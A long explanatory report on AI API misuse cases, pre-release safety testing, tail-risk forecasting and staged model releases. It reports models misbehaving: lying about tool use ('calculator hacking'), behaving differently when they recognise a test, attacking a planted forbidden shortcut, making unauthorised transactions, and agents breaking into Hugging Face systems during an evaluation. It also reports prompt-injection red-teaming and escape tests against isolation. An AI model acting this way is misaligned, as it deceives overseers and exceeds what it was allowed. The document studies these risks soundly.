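The best-documented case of API misuse is spam. *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that posted advertisements for a dubious service for raising sites' search rankings in the contact forms and chat boxes of small companies' websites. The program sent text from each website to an OpenAI model and asked for a marketing message that mentioned the business. Every message was therefore different, which probably helped the messages get past filters that look for repeated text. SentinelLABS estimates that the program targeted more than 400,000 websites and successfully spammed at least 80,000.

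Goodin (2025), in *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*, reported that the campaign had gone unnoticed for at least four months. SentinelLABS does not give that figure, but its dates are consistent with it. The oldest files are from September 2024, and the count of 80,000 comes from files from January 2025. Other files are dated as late as April, when the report was published, so the campaign may have lasted about seven months. OpenAI disabled the API key after hearing from SentinelLABS, and its published reply thanked the researchers and did not claim that OpenAI had found the campaign first.

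By then, OpenAI had forbidden spam for more than four years, so a better list of forbidden uses would not have helped. The spam was hard to recognise because the program's instructions asked for a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages, and a legitimate agency might send much the same request. Writing marketing material is also a common use of these models, according to Anthropic's figures.

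The volume wasn't large by the API's standards either. If the program generated one message for each of 420,000 websites and each request used 1,000 tokens, the whole campaign would have used 420 million tokens, or about four seconds of traffic at the rate OpenAI reported in October 2025. But every version of the program used one of the same two API keys, so OpenAI could in principle have seen the messages as a group.

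### A Reddit bot built on someone else's application

Harm can also start with a well-meant application. In 2020 the developer Murat Ayfer offered Philosopher AI, an app that generated text with GPT-3. Someone apparently automated it and posted the results on Reddit under the name thegentlemetre. According to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), the account posted about once a minute on a forum with more than 30 million users.

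Many of the posts were harmless, including a popular story about people who live in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. In a discussion among people who had once been suicidal, the bot posted a fabricated account of its own suicidal feelings, in which it thanked its parents for their support. The post received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

Reddit users discovered the bot after just over a week. Cuthbertson (2020), in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, reports that one of them asked how anyone could write such long posts so quickly. Philip Winston, a software engineer, suspected GPT-3, and another user noticed the resemblance to Philosopher AI and told Ayfer. Ayfer confirmed that the bot was using his app, found that the app's protection against bots seemed to be broken, and said he would fix it immediately. The posts then stopped.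 Neither report mentions any role for OpenAI in the discovery.

OpenAI had expected people to use its models for deception on social media, but it had mostly considered campaigns with a political or commercial aim, and this bot had no obvious aim. The people it deceived had never used Philosopher AI or the API. They had only offered sympathy to what they thought was a real person.

### Nabla's medical chatbot

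The French health-technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 in October 2020 without putting any patients at risk. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, ranks six uses roughly from the least to the most medically sensitive: appointments, insurance questions, mental health support, medical documentation, medical questions and diagnosis.

GPT-3 made serious mistakes across this range. It suggested a 7 p.m. appointment despite a time limit the patient had given earlier. It found the price of an X-ray in a table of insurance benefits but could not add up the prices of several examinations. In a test of diagnosis, it missed a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blockage in the lungs. The Register's *Researchers made an OpenAI GPT-3 medical chatbot as an experiment* (2020) reports that in the test of mental health support, a mock patient asked whether to commit suicide, and the model answered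 that he should.

Nabla's own staff noticed the failure during the test, so it never reached a real patient. OpenAI had also predicted the general problem. Its guidelines listed diagnosis as an unsupported use and classed healthcare as high stakes, because people rely on medical information for life-or-death decisions.

This explanation fits the missed embolism better than the reply about suicide, which contained no medical information. Nabla had ranked six tasks by sensitivity, based mainly on how much medicine each involved, and the ranking did not predict which one would produce the worst answer. It placed mental health support as the third least sensitive and thought it was probably one of GPT-3's best uses in healthcare. Even after the tests, the researchers suggested that the model could chat with overworked doctors.

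The case also shows how a failed test can be recorded as an injury. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, lists Nabla's customers as allegedly harmed, although the test used a mock patient and the same entry records that nobody deployed the system. The database has since downgraded the case from an incident to an issue.

### The FoloToy teddy bear

Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested it alongside other AI toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). In short conversations, the bear often gave some information about an unsuitable subject and then changed the topic. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and raised sexual subjects the researchers had not mentioned.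 It also told them where to look for knives and pills.

The researchers also got a description of how to light a match, but for that they had selected a model from Mistral, a French lab, in the bear's settings. Veltman (2025), in *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, mentions advice about lighting matches in connection with OpenAI's decision to suspend FoloToy, though at least that part of the bear's bad advice came from a competitor's model. When a developer lets customers switch models, a product's failure is not always the fault of the lab named in the news.

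Veltman also refers to advice given to minors, but only researchers talked to the bear in these tests. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the same way. Their tests are good evidence that the bear lacked reliable safeguards, but little evidence of how many children heard anything harmful.

PIRG found the problem, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy about a day after PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. It is unclear how long the bear had been behaving this way. OpenAI told Veltman that it monitors developers and enforces its rules on protecting minors, but an outside group published the evidence first. FoloToy withdrew its products for a time. By December the bear was on sale again, and *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG no longer got the same answers about matches and sex.

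OpenAI should have anticipated most of this failure. It had announced a partnership with the toy company Mattel earlier that year, and its usage policies required developers to protect minors. It told PIRG that children under 13 may not use any of its models. In August 2025 it had acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Curio's talking rocket, which also appeared to use OpenAI's models in part, kept to much clearer limits in long conversations. This suggests the toy companies' own safeguards accounted for much of the difference, although PIRG could not establish exactly which models the rocket used. OpenAI had correctly identified the vulnerable users but left much of their protection to developers.

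### A voice model attached to a gun mount

In January 2025 a video spread of a motorised rifle that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands from its builder, an engineer known online as STS 3D. He had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for live spoken conversation. The rifle appeared to be firing blanks, and the video does not suggest that he intended to hurt anyone, but the project clearly violated OpenAI's usage policies, which ban using its services to develop or use weapons.

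Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop. The company said it did this before the press asked about it, but the public may already have known. *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI* reports that the video had begun to attract wider attention earlier the same week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI shuts down developer who made AI powered gun turret* says OpenAI had viewed the video, although the statement it quotes does not mention this.

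OpenAI therefore seems to have acted within days of the video becoming popular. It is not publicly known how long the gun had been connected to the API before then. The requests alone might not have alerted OpenAI, because the engineer told the model that he was under attack from the front left and front right, and a person playing a war game could say the same thing. The rifle was on the developer's side of the API, where OpenAI could not see it.

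### What the detected cases leave out

Publicly known cases may understate how often labs find problems themselves. Outsiders discovered the Reddit bot, AkiraBot and the teddy bear's failures, and a discovery by journalists or researchers is far more likely to make the news than an account that a lab closes quietly. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors by 2022, and the public knows almost nothing about most of them.

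Undetected cases can also distort comparisons between kinds of misuse. Suppose 1,000 spammers and 1,000 propagandists use an API, and the lab catches 10% of the spammers and 50% of the propagandists. It will record 100 cases of spam and 500 of propaganda, and may conclude that propaganda is five times as common.

OpenAI had originally designed its detection to find political content and malware, so it may have missed a larger share of other misuse. It still found a range of other misuse by 2022, which is fairly strong evidence that its first assessment was too narrow. But these findings are poor evidence of how common each kind was, especially since OpenAI changed its detection as it learned about new cases.

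### What kind of error was it?

| Harm | What OpenAI had said or done beforehand | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | Promised in June 2020 to cut it off | Expected too little of it |
| Racist role-play | Launch list had no category that clearly covered it | Probably missed the category |
| Political manipulation | Prepared for it before launch | Focused too narrowly on long texts |
| Malware | Expected it from Codex | Little error about the category |
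| Encouragement of suicide by a medical chatbot | Classed healthcare as high stakes | Explained the danger mainly as wrong medical information |
| Sexual content from a toy | Required developers to protect minors | Relied too much on the developer |
| Voice-controlled gun | Prohibited weapons | No clear error of prediction |

OpenAI seldom missed a whole category of misuse or failure. Its clearest error was underestimating how common some misuses would be, as it admitted in 2022. It also tended to think of harm as something bad actors do to the public. That view was less suited to cases like the Reddit users who comforted a bot, or the Malaysian model whose photographs appeared on MoltMatch in 2026. The teddy bear is a poor example of this mistake, because OpenAI had specifically told developers to protect children.

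The list of categories also deserves less credit than it seems to, because the categories are so broad. "Spam" covers both an advertisement for a fake medicine and 80,000 personalised messages to small businesses, so a lab that predicts spam is almost certain to be right. It would have been more useful to estimate how many accounts OpenAI would close for spam in the first year, and how many for propaganda. OpenAI could then have compared those estimates with its records and moved staff from one problem to the other before 2022.

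## What can tests before release show about applications that do not exist yet?

Before release, a lab can measure how a new model responds to requests that its staff wrote and to requests that people sent to older models. It can also estimate how often rare faults will occur among similar requests. But it can't test an application that nobody has built yet, even by running more tests of the same kind.

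### What a lab tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows what such testing can involve. It describes the abilities and risks of a model released in September 2026. OpenAI concluded from capability tests that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Refusal tests checked whether Astra turned down harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In red-teaming, people and other models tried to get it to break its rules. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model read. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% against an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran a similar range of tests on Claude Opus 4.6, including assessments of honesty and of users' wellbeing.

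OpenAI builds its refusal tests from difficult conversations in real use that its existing models did not yet handle well. One way to find such conversations is to look for users whose mood got worse. When OpenAI had models search old ChatGPT conversations for this, the ones they found were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec. Tests made from hard cases are useful for checking whether a new model handles known problems better than the last one, but not for predicting how often things will go wrong. OpenAI warns several times that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

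A perfect score is also limited evidence. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI notes that this result does not prove Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the exercise covered only two planted services.

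### The arithmetic of rare faults

Suppose a model has a fault that occurs once in 10 million requests (all the numbers in this example are invented). The lab tests the model with 100,000 requests. The chance that it sees the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%.

Suppose a fault occurs about once in 10 million requests. The lab's tests will almost certainly miss it, since the lab would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. If customers then send 100 million requests a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. That would hardly bother anyone if the fault were a wrong verb in a language app, but it would if the fault were an unauthorised bank transfer.

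The average number of harmful answers a model gives in a day is different from the chance that it gives at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The average is one harmful answer a day, but some days will have several and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

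If n tests find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from solving for the fault rate p that would leave only a 5% chance of n clean tests in a row. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p as about −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3.

After 100,000 tests without a fault, the fault rate could still be 0.003%, or one in 33,000. At 100 million requests a day, that would mean 3,000 faults a day. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same figures to describe the limits of its sample of 100,000 conversations.

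The rule works only if the lab draws its tests at random from the same mix of requests that the model will receive later. If a model answers a hundred thousand homework questions without a fault, the lab cannot use that result to put an upper limit on how often the model will fail as an agent managing someone's bank account.

### Sending the same request ten thousand times

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request many times and then answer it. A lab that samples one answer per request will miss this. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, with the randomness switched off, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With the randomness on and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For the safest of the five models,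 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled from that version instead. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and counted harmless answers as zero. The average over all answers estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. This method matched the estimates from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

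The researchers also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for an API because each developer's program adds different instructions to the end user's words. Even a very precise measurement of the risk for one wording could therefore be far off for the next application.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test prompts

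In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict how risky the riskiest prompt among tens of thousands would be after testing only a few hundred. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce a certain harmful output. A lab can measure this probability even when it is tiny and the model has never produced the output in a test.

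They then looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. If p is the probability for the riskiest of n prompts, −log p falls roughly as a power of n, so plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a roughly straight line. They fitted this line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extended it to larger n.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60. The lab would have reason to worry, even though the highest chance it found in testing was one in 10,000.

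Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models, with prompts that sought instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another version of Claude wrote the prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were.

The average error across settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A forecast within a factor of ten has an error of at most 1, so the 28% of forecasts outside that range must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were useful but some were far off, and a lab would not know beforehand which it had. The method tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

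Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but misses answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that would indicate those instructions. The method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

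Another of their experiments comes closer to what happens on an API. Claude wrote 100,000 sets of developer instructions for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers measured how likely each set made the model to choose, say, the power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest of these probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on questions where no test instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is where a lab would most need a forecast. So a lab can forecast how a model reacts to a wide range of developers' instructions, as long as real developers' instructions are roughly like the ones Claude wrote. The test also covers only answers to multiple-choice questions, not what an agent would do with tools.

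Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when later requests differ in kind from the test prompts. They note that attackers adapt to a model and that people may use it in new settings as its abilities grow. Their forecasts also spanned at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million requests a day would require a forecast across five. They expect the line to continue that far but haven't tested it.

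### Replaying old conversations

A more direct way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI's researchers published work on this idea in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method. The researchers take random ChatGPT conversations, remove details that could identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next answer, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of fault, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of faulty answers is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same check on real answers and compare the result with the forecast.

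The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts, and with the assumption that the new model will have the same fault rates as the old one.

| Forecast | Replay | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a fault would become more or less common, 27 cases | 20 correct | Difficult prompts: 16 correct |
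| The same, for the 13 cases that changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 correct | Difficult prompts: 7 correct |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, 9 kinds of harmful content | Better for 6 | Difficult prompts: better for 3 |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, all 20 kinds of fault | Better for 11 | Previous model's rates: better for 9 |

Replay did clearly better than the difficult prompts when rates changed a lot. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses in those cases concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism tests, so they could not show a change.

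The last row is less encouraging because, on average, replay was no better than assuming that nothing would change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) emphasises the faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where replay did better, but a lab doesn't know in advance which faults those will be. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be 15, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

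That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had been looking for it. The researchers found it with an automatic search for new faults when they later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1. A lab can therefore discover a fault it hadn't thought of, which ordinary tests rarely allow. But this is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the search was designed to catch any new fault that occurred in at least one in 35,000 answers. At 100 million answers a day, a fault at that rate would occur nearly 2,900 times daily.

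The researchers recorded their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model came out. Once it was out, they revised those forecasts, after improving the replay software but before looking at the real rates. The study is also OpenAI's assessment of its own method.

Replay also has the advantage that the model can't easily recognise it as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, ordinary tests will make it look safer than it is.

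Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agents acted on have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the lab wants to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and asked another model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first the simulation fooled that model only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

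### Requests that nobody has sent yet

The age of the replayed requests mattered surprisingly little for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 itself, with GPT-5.4 writing the new answers both times, so that only the requests differed. They concluded that if they had imitated ChatGPT's software perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from flaws in the replay.

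This is good evidence for one chat product over a few months, when successive models had similar capabilities. It excludes API traffic, business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A pilot programme in which Anthropic analysed real conversations for outside researchers also excluded API customers. Even if OpenAI included API traffic, it could not replay requests made under a zero data retention agreement, because it doesn't keep them.

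Sheahan and Carroll tested predictions from much older requests by replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, with models released up to three years later. The predictions were fairly good for ordinary chat. For the six kinds of fault most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of about 11. Still, larger errors are to be expected for these faults. People in 2023 did not ask a chatbot to spend an hour working through a folder of files, so their conversations contain few situations in which a model could lie about having done so.

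Traffic recorded from an old model contains few, if any, examples of applications that only a new model makes possible. If the old model could not do a job, few people asked it to, and those who tried probably gave up, leaving only short, failed attempts. OpenClaw did not exist before November 2025, so a test that replayed traffic from that October would have included none of the requests it makes every half hour to check for tasks.

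More tests can't fix this. In another invented case, the replayed traffic has a fault rate of one in a million. After release, a new kind of agent sends 10% of all requests and has a fault rate of one in 10,000. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 11 in a million, which is about 11 times the lab's forecast. The forecast would be just as wrong after a billion replayed conversations. With 100 million requests a day, the lab expects 100 faults a day and gets about 1,090.

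A lab can get some early experience with new uses from its own staff. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its work on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra's simulated sessions produced about 53% fewer warnings of serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety for customers, because employees and customers use the model differently. Engineers at an AI lab are unlikely, for example, to put the model in a toy such as a teddy bear.

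### Testing the finished application

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current tests often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website. More than a hundred experts prepared the report, with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

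One response is to test the whole application with the people who will use it, instead of testing the model alone. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They proposed testing a model's abilities, then how people interact with it in a particular setting, and then its wider effects on society.

OpenAI's Astra tests show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the application around it. The company placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and sales software, and gave them tasks that could easily go wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI gave the same model instructions about when to ask the user for approval, the figure fell to 7.4%. A developer who leaves out such instructions could end up with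 a much more dangerous product than the one the lab tested. The instructions made less difference for Astra, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

The talking toys described earlier support the same argument. If FoloToy's bear and Curio's better-behaved rocket had run on the same model, a test of that model would have given them the same score. The consumer group found the difference in their behavior by talking to the toys.

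Developers have to do most of this testing, since a lab cannot examine thousands of products that keep changing. But small developers can't run many tests, and the rule of three applies to them too. If the firm behind the vet clinic's text box tries 300 typical messages and finds no fault, the true fault rate could still be 1%, or one fault every two or three days at 40 messages a day. The firm would catch a bad instruction or a broken connection to the calendar, but it would probably miss a rare failure of the model, which the lab is much more likely to find.

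The lab can also build imitation applications, as OpenAI did, or let a limited group of real developers try the model first. Otherwise, a new application cannot be tested until the API opens, but its developer can still test it before releasing it to users.

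## How does staged release work, and what does it reveal?

A lab can release a model in stages and decide after each one whether to go further. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing it with their strongest models. The early stages can reveal faults in the model and its safeguards. They reveal much less about unforeseen uses, because labs admit only a few people at first, and those people often have similar jobs.

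### Staging people and staging capabilities

A lab can widen access in stages, for example by starting with its own staff, then adding a few companies, and finally accepting anyone who signs up. It can also release capabilities in stages, by holding back a larger version, capping the length of outputs or blocking subjects such as hacking. Many releases combine the two, so a hospital's security team may get an answer that the same model refuses to give a stranger.

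At each step, the lab should learn something it could not have learned from the previous one. Suppose a new model is unusually good at chemistry, and the lab has built a filter to block questions about poisons. The lab's staff can check whether the filter stops obvious requests. Forty outside companies can then show whether it interferes with legitimate work. One of them might be the firm behind the vet clinic's text box, whose customers need to know how much chocolate would kill a dog. After that, a few thousand developers from a waiting list might build products that nobody at the lab had thought of.

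The lab also needs to decide beforehand what would make it stop. If the filter blocks one in five questions from vets, the lab could delay the next step or go ahead and fix the problem later, and a company with a launch date will be tempted to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets stopping rules for severe harm. If a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs them during development. These rules depend on what the model can do, so they do not help OpenAI decide whether it has seen enough of what developers build.

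### GPT-2 and the GPT-3 waiting list

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages of increasing capability. In February 2019 it published the weights of the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the largest in November. That year, Irene Solaiman, then at OpenAI, and her co-authors explained that the pauses gave people time to study each version before the next came out.

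The pauses between releases produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI said that this small difference made it more inclined to release the largest model, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. But OpenAI could not undo a release once the weights were out.

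OpenAI staged the release of the GPT-3 API mainly by controlling who got access, through a waiting list and a review of each application. It also capped how much text an account could process (token quotas) and how quickly (rate limits). When a product outgrows its quota, the developer has to ask for more, and OpenAI can review the use again. But these reviews cover only what the developer proposes, not what end users will do. OpenAI knew AI Dungeon well but did not anticipate how some of its players would use it.

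OpenAI ended the waiting list on November 18, 2021, seventeen months after the API opened. OpenAI (2021) attributed the decision to progress with safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter for developers, and ways to review applications and monitor for misuse. The announcement gave no figures for how often reviewers rejected applications or how often the filter was right, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards were ready.

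On the same day that it let more people use the API, OpenAI narrowed what developers could do with it. It prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it intended to allow acceptable use in some categories once the system improved. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before launch, citing better automated monitoring.

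### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for finding and fixing flaws before attackers had similar tools.

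Glasswing was meant more to give defenders a head start than to discover new uses. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. That is sensible, although safeguards that work on a weaker model may fail on a stronger one.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also gained access.

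Anthropic had learned from the preview that finding flaws now took less time than the human work of verifying, reporting and patching them, so it planned to put more of its support into repairs. This lesson was useful, but it was about the use for which Anthropic had chosen the partners.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access to such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other lab had either. One week later it launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". The move from a handful of organisations to a public version took nine weeks, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted its speed.

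The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the design of Fable 5 suggests an explanation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and a new restricted version, Mythos 5, were the same model with different safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train another). Fable 5 then either refused the request or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user about the switch. Anthropic had written on June 2 that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. A filter that blocks most of a subject can be strong without being precise, and Anthropic warned that Fable 5's safeguards might also block legitimate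 work.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The safeguards therefore seem to have little effect on ordinary scientific work, at least on that test. For two cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives a score only for Mythos 5.2, so the safeguards' effect on security work is unclear.

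Organisations can now apply for access instead of waiting for Anthropic to pick them. Since October 6, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. It previously had one level and did not include Mythos models. The price of input tokens has also fallen, from $25 per million for Mythos Preview to $8 per million for Mythos 5.2. But the levels are no longer strictly stages, because Anthropic has not committed to opening the highest one to everybody.

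### GPT-5.6 and the June executive order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security, which CyberScoop described as scaled back. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, the order set up a voluntary arrangement under which labs can give the US government up to 30 days to check certain advanced models for threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse before trusted partners receive them.

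OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26. It said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners. It had told the government who was taking part but did not publish the partners' names.

Press reports suggest that the government approved customers as well as receiving a list of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report by The Information that Sam Altman wrote in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Two White House offices had reportedly pushed for the limited release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned OpenAI not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. The Next Web (2026) called this the first release of an advanced American model to a government-managed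 list of customers, which went further than the executive order.

The preview also released capabilities in stages. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that approved organisations could use both the standard versions and versions with relaxed safeguards. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks and promised to keep testing during the preview. Little public evidence shows what those tests changed.

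### GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra, its next major model, could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The company expanded its tests, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and slowed development until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI released Astra broadly on September 3 but kept its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Others would get access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

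The ordinary version of Astra also refused a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI judged to be higher risk. The general safeguards had improved too. On tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other checks outside the model were supposed to catch some of the requests it didn't refuse.

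A separate monitor watched for unauthorised actions by the model itself. If it paused a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user might be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API would stop. OpenAI warned that this could happen to legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A developer whose bookkeeping agent runs overnight would therefore need a way to recover from a half-finished job.

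### Which protections OpenAI relies on at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI strengthened its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July 2026.

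During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, on machines cut off from other systems. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, to test whether the isolation would hold against a model of that ability.

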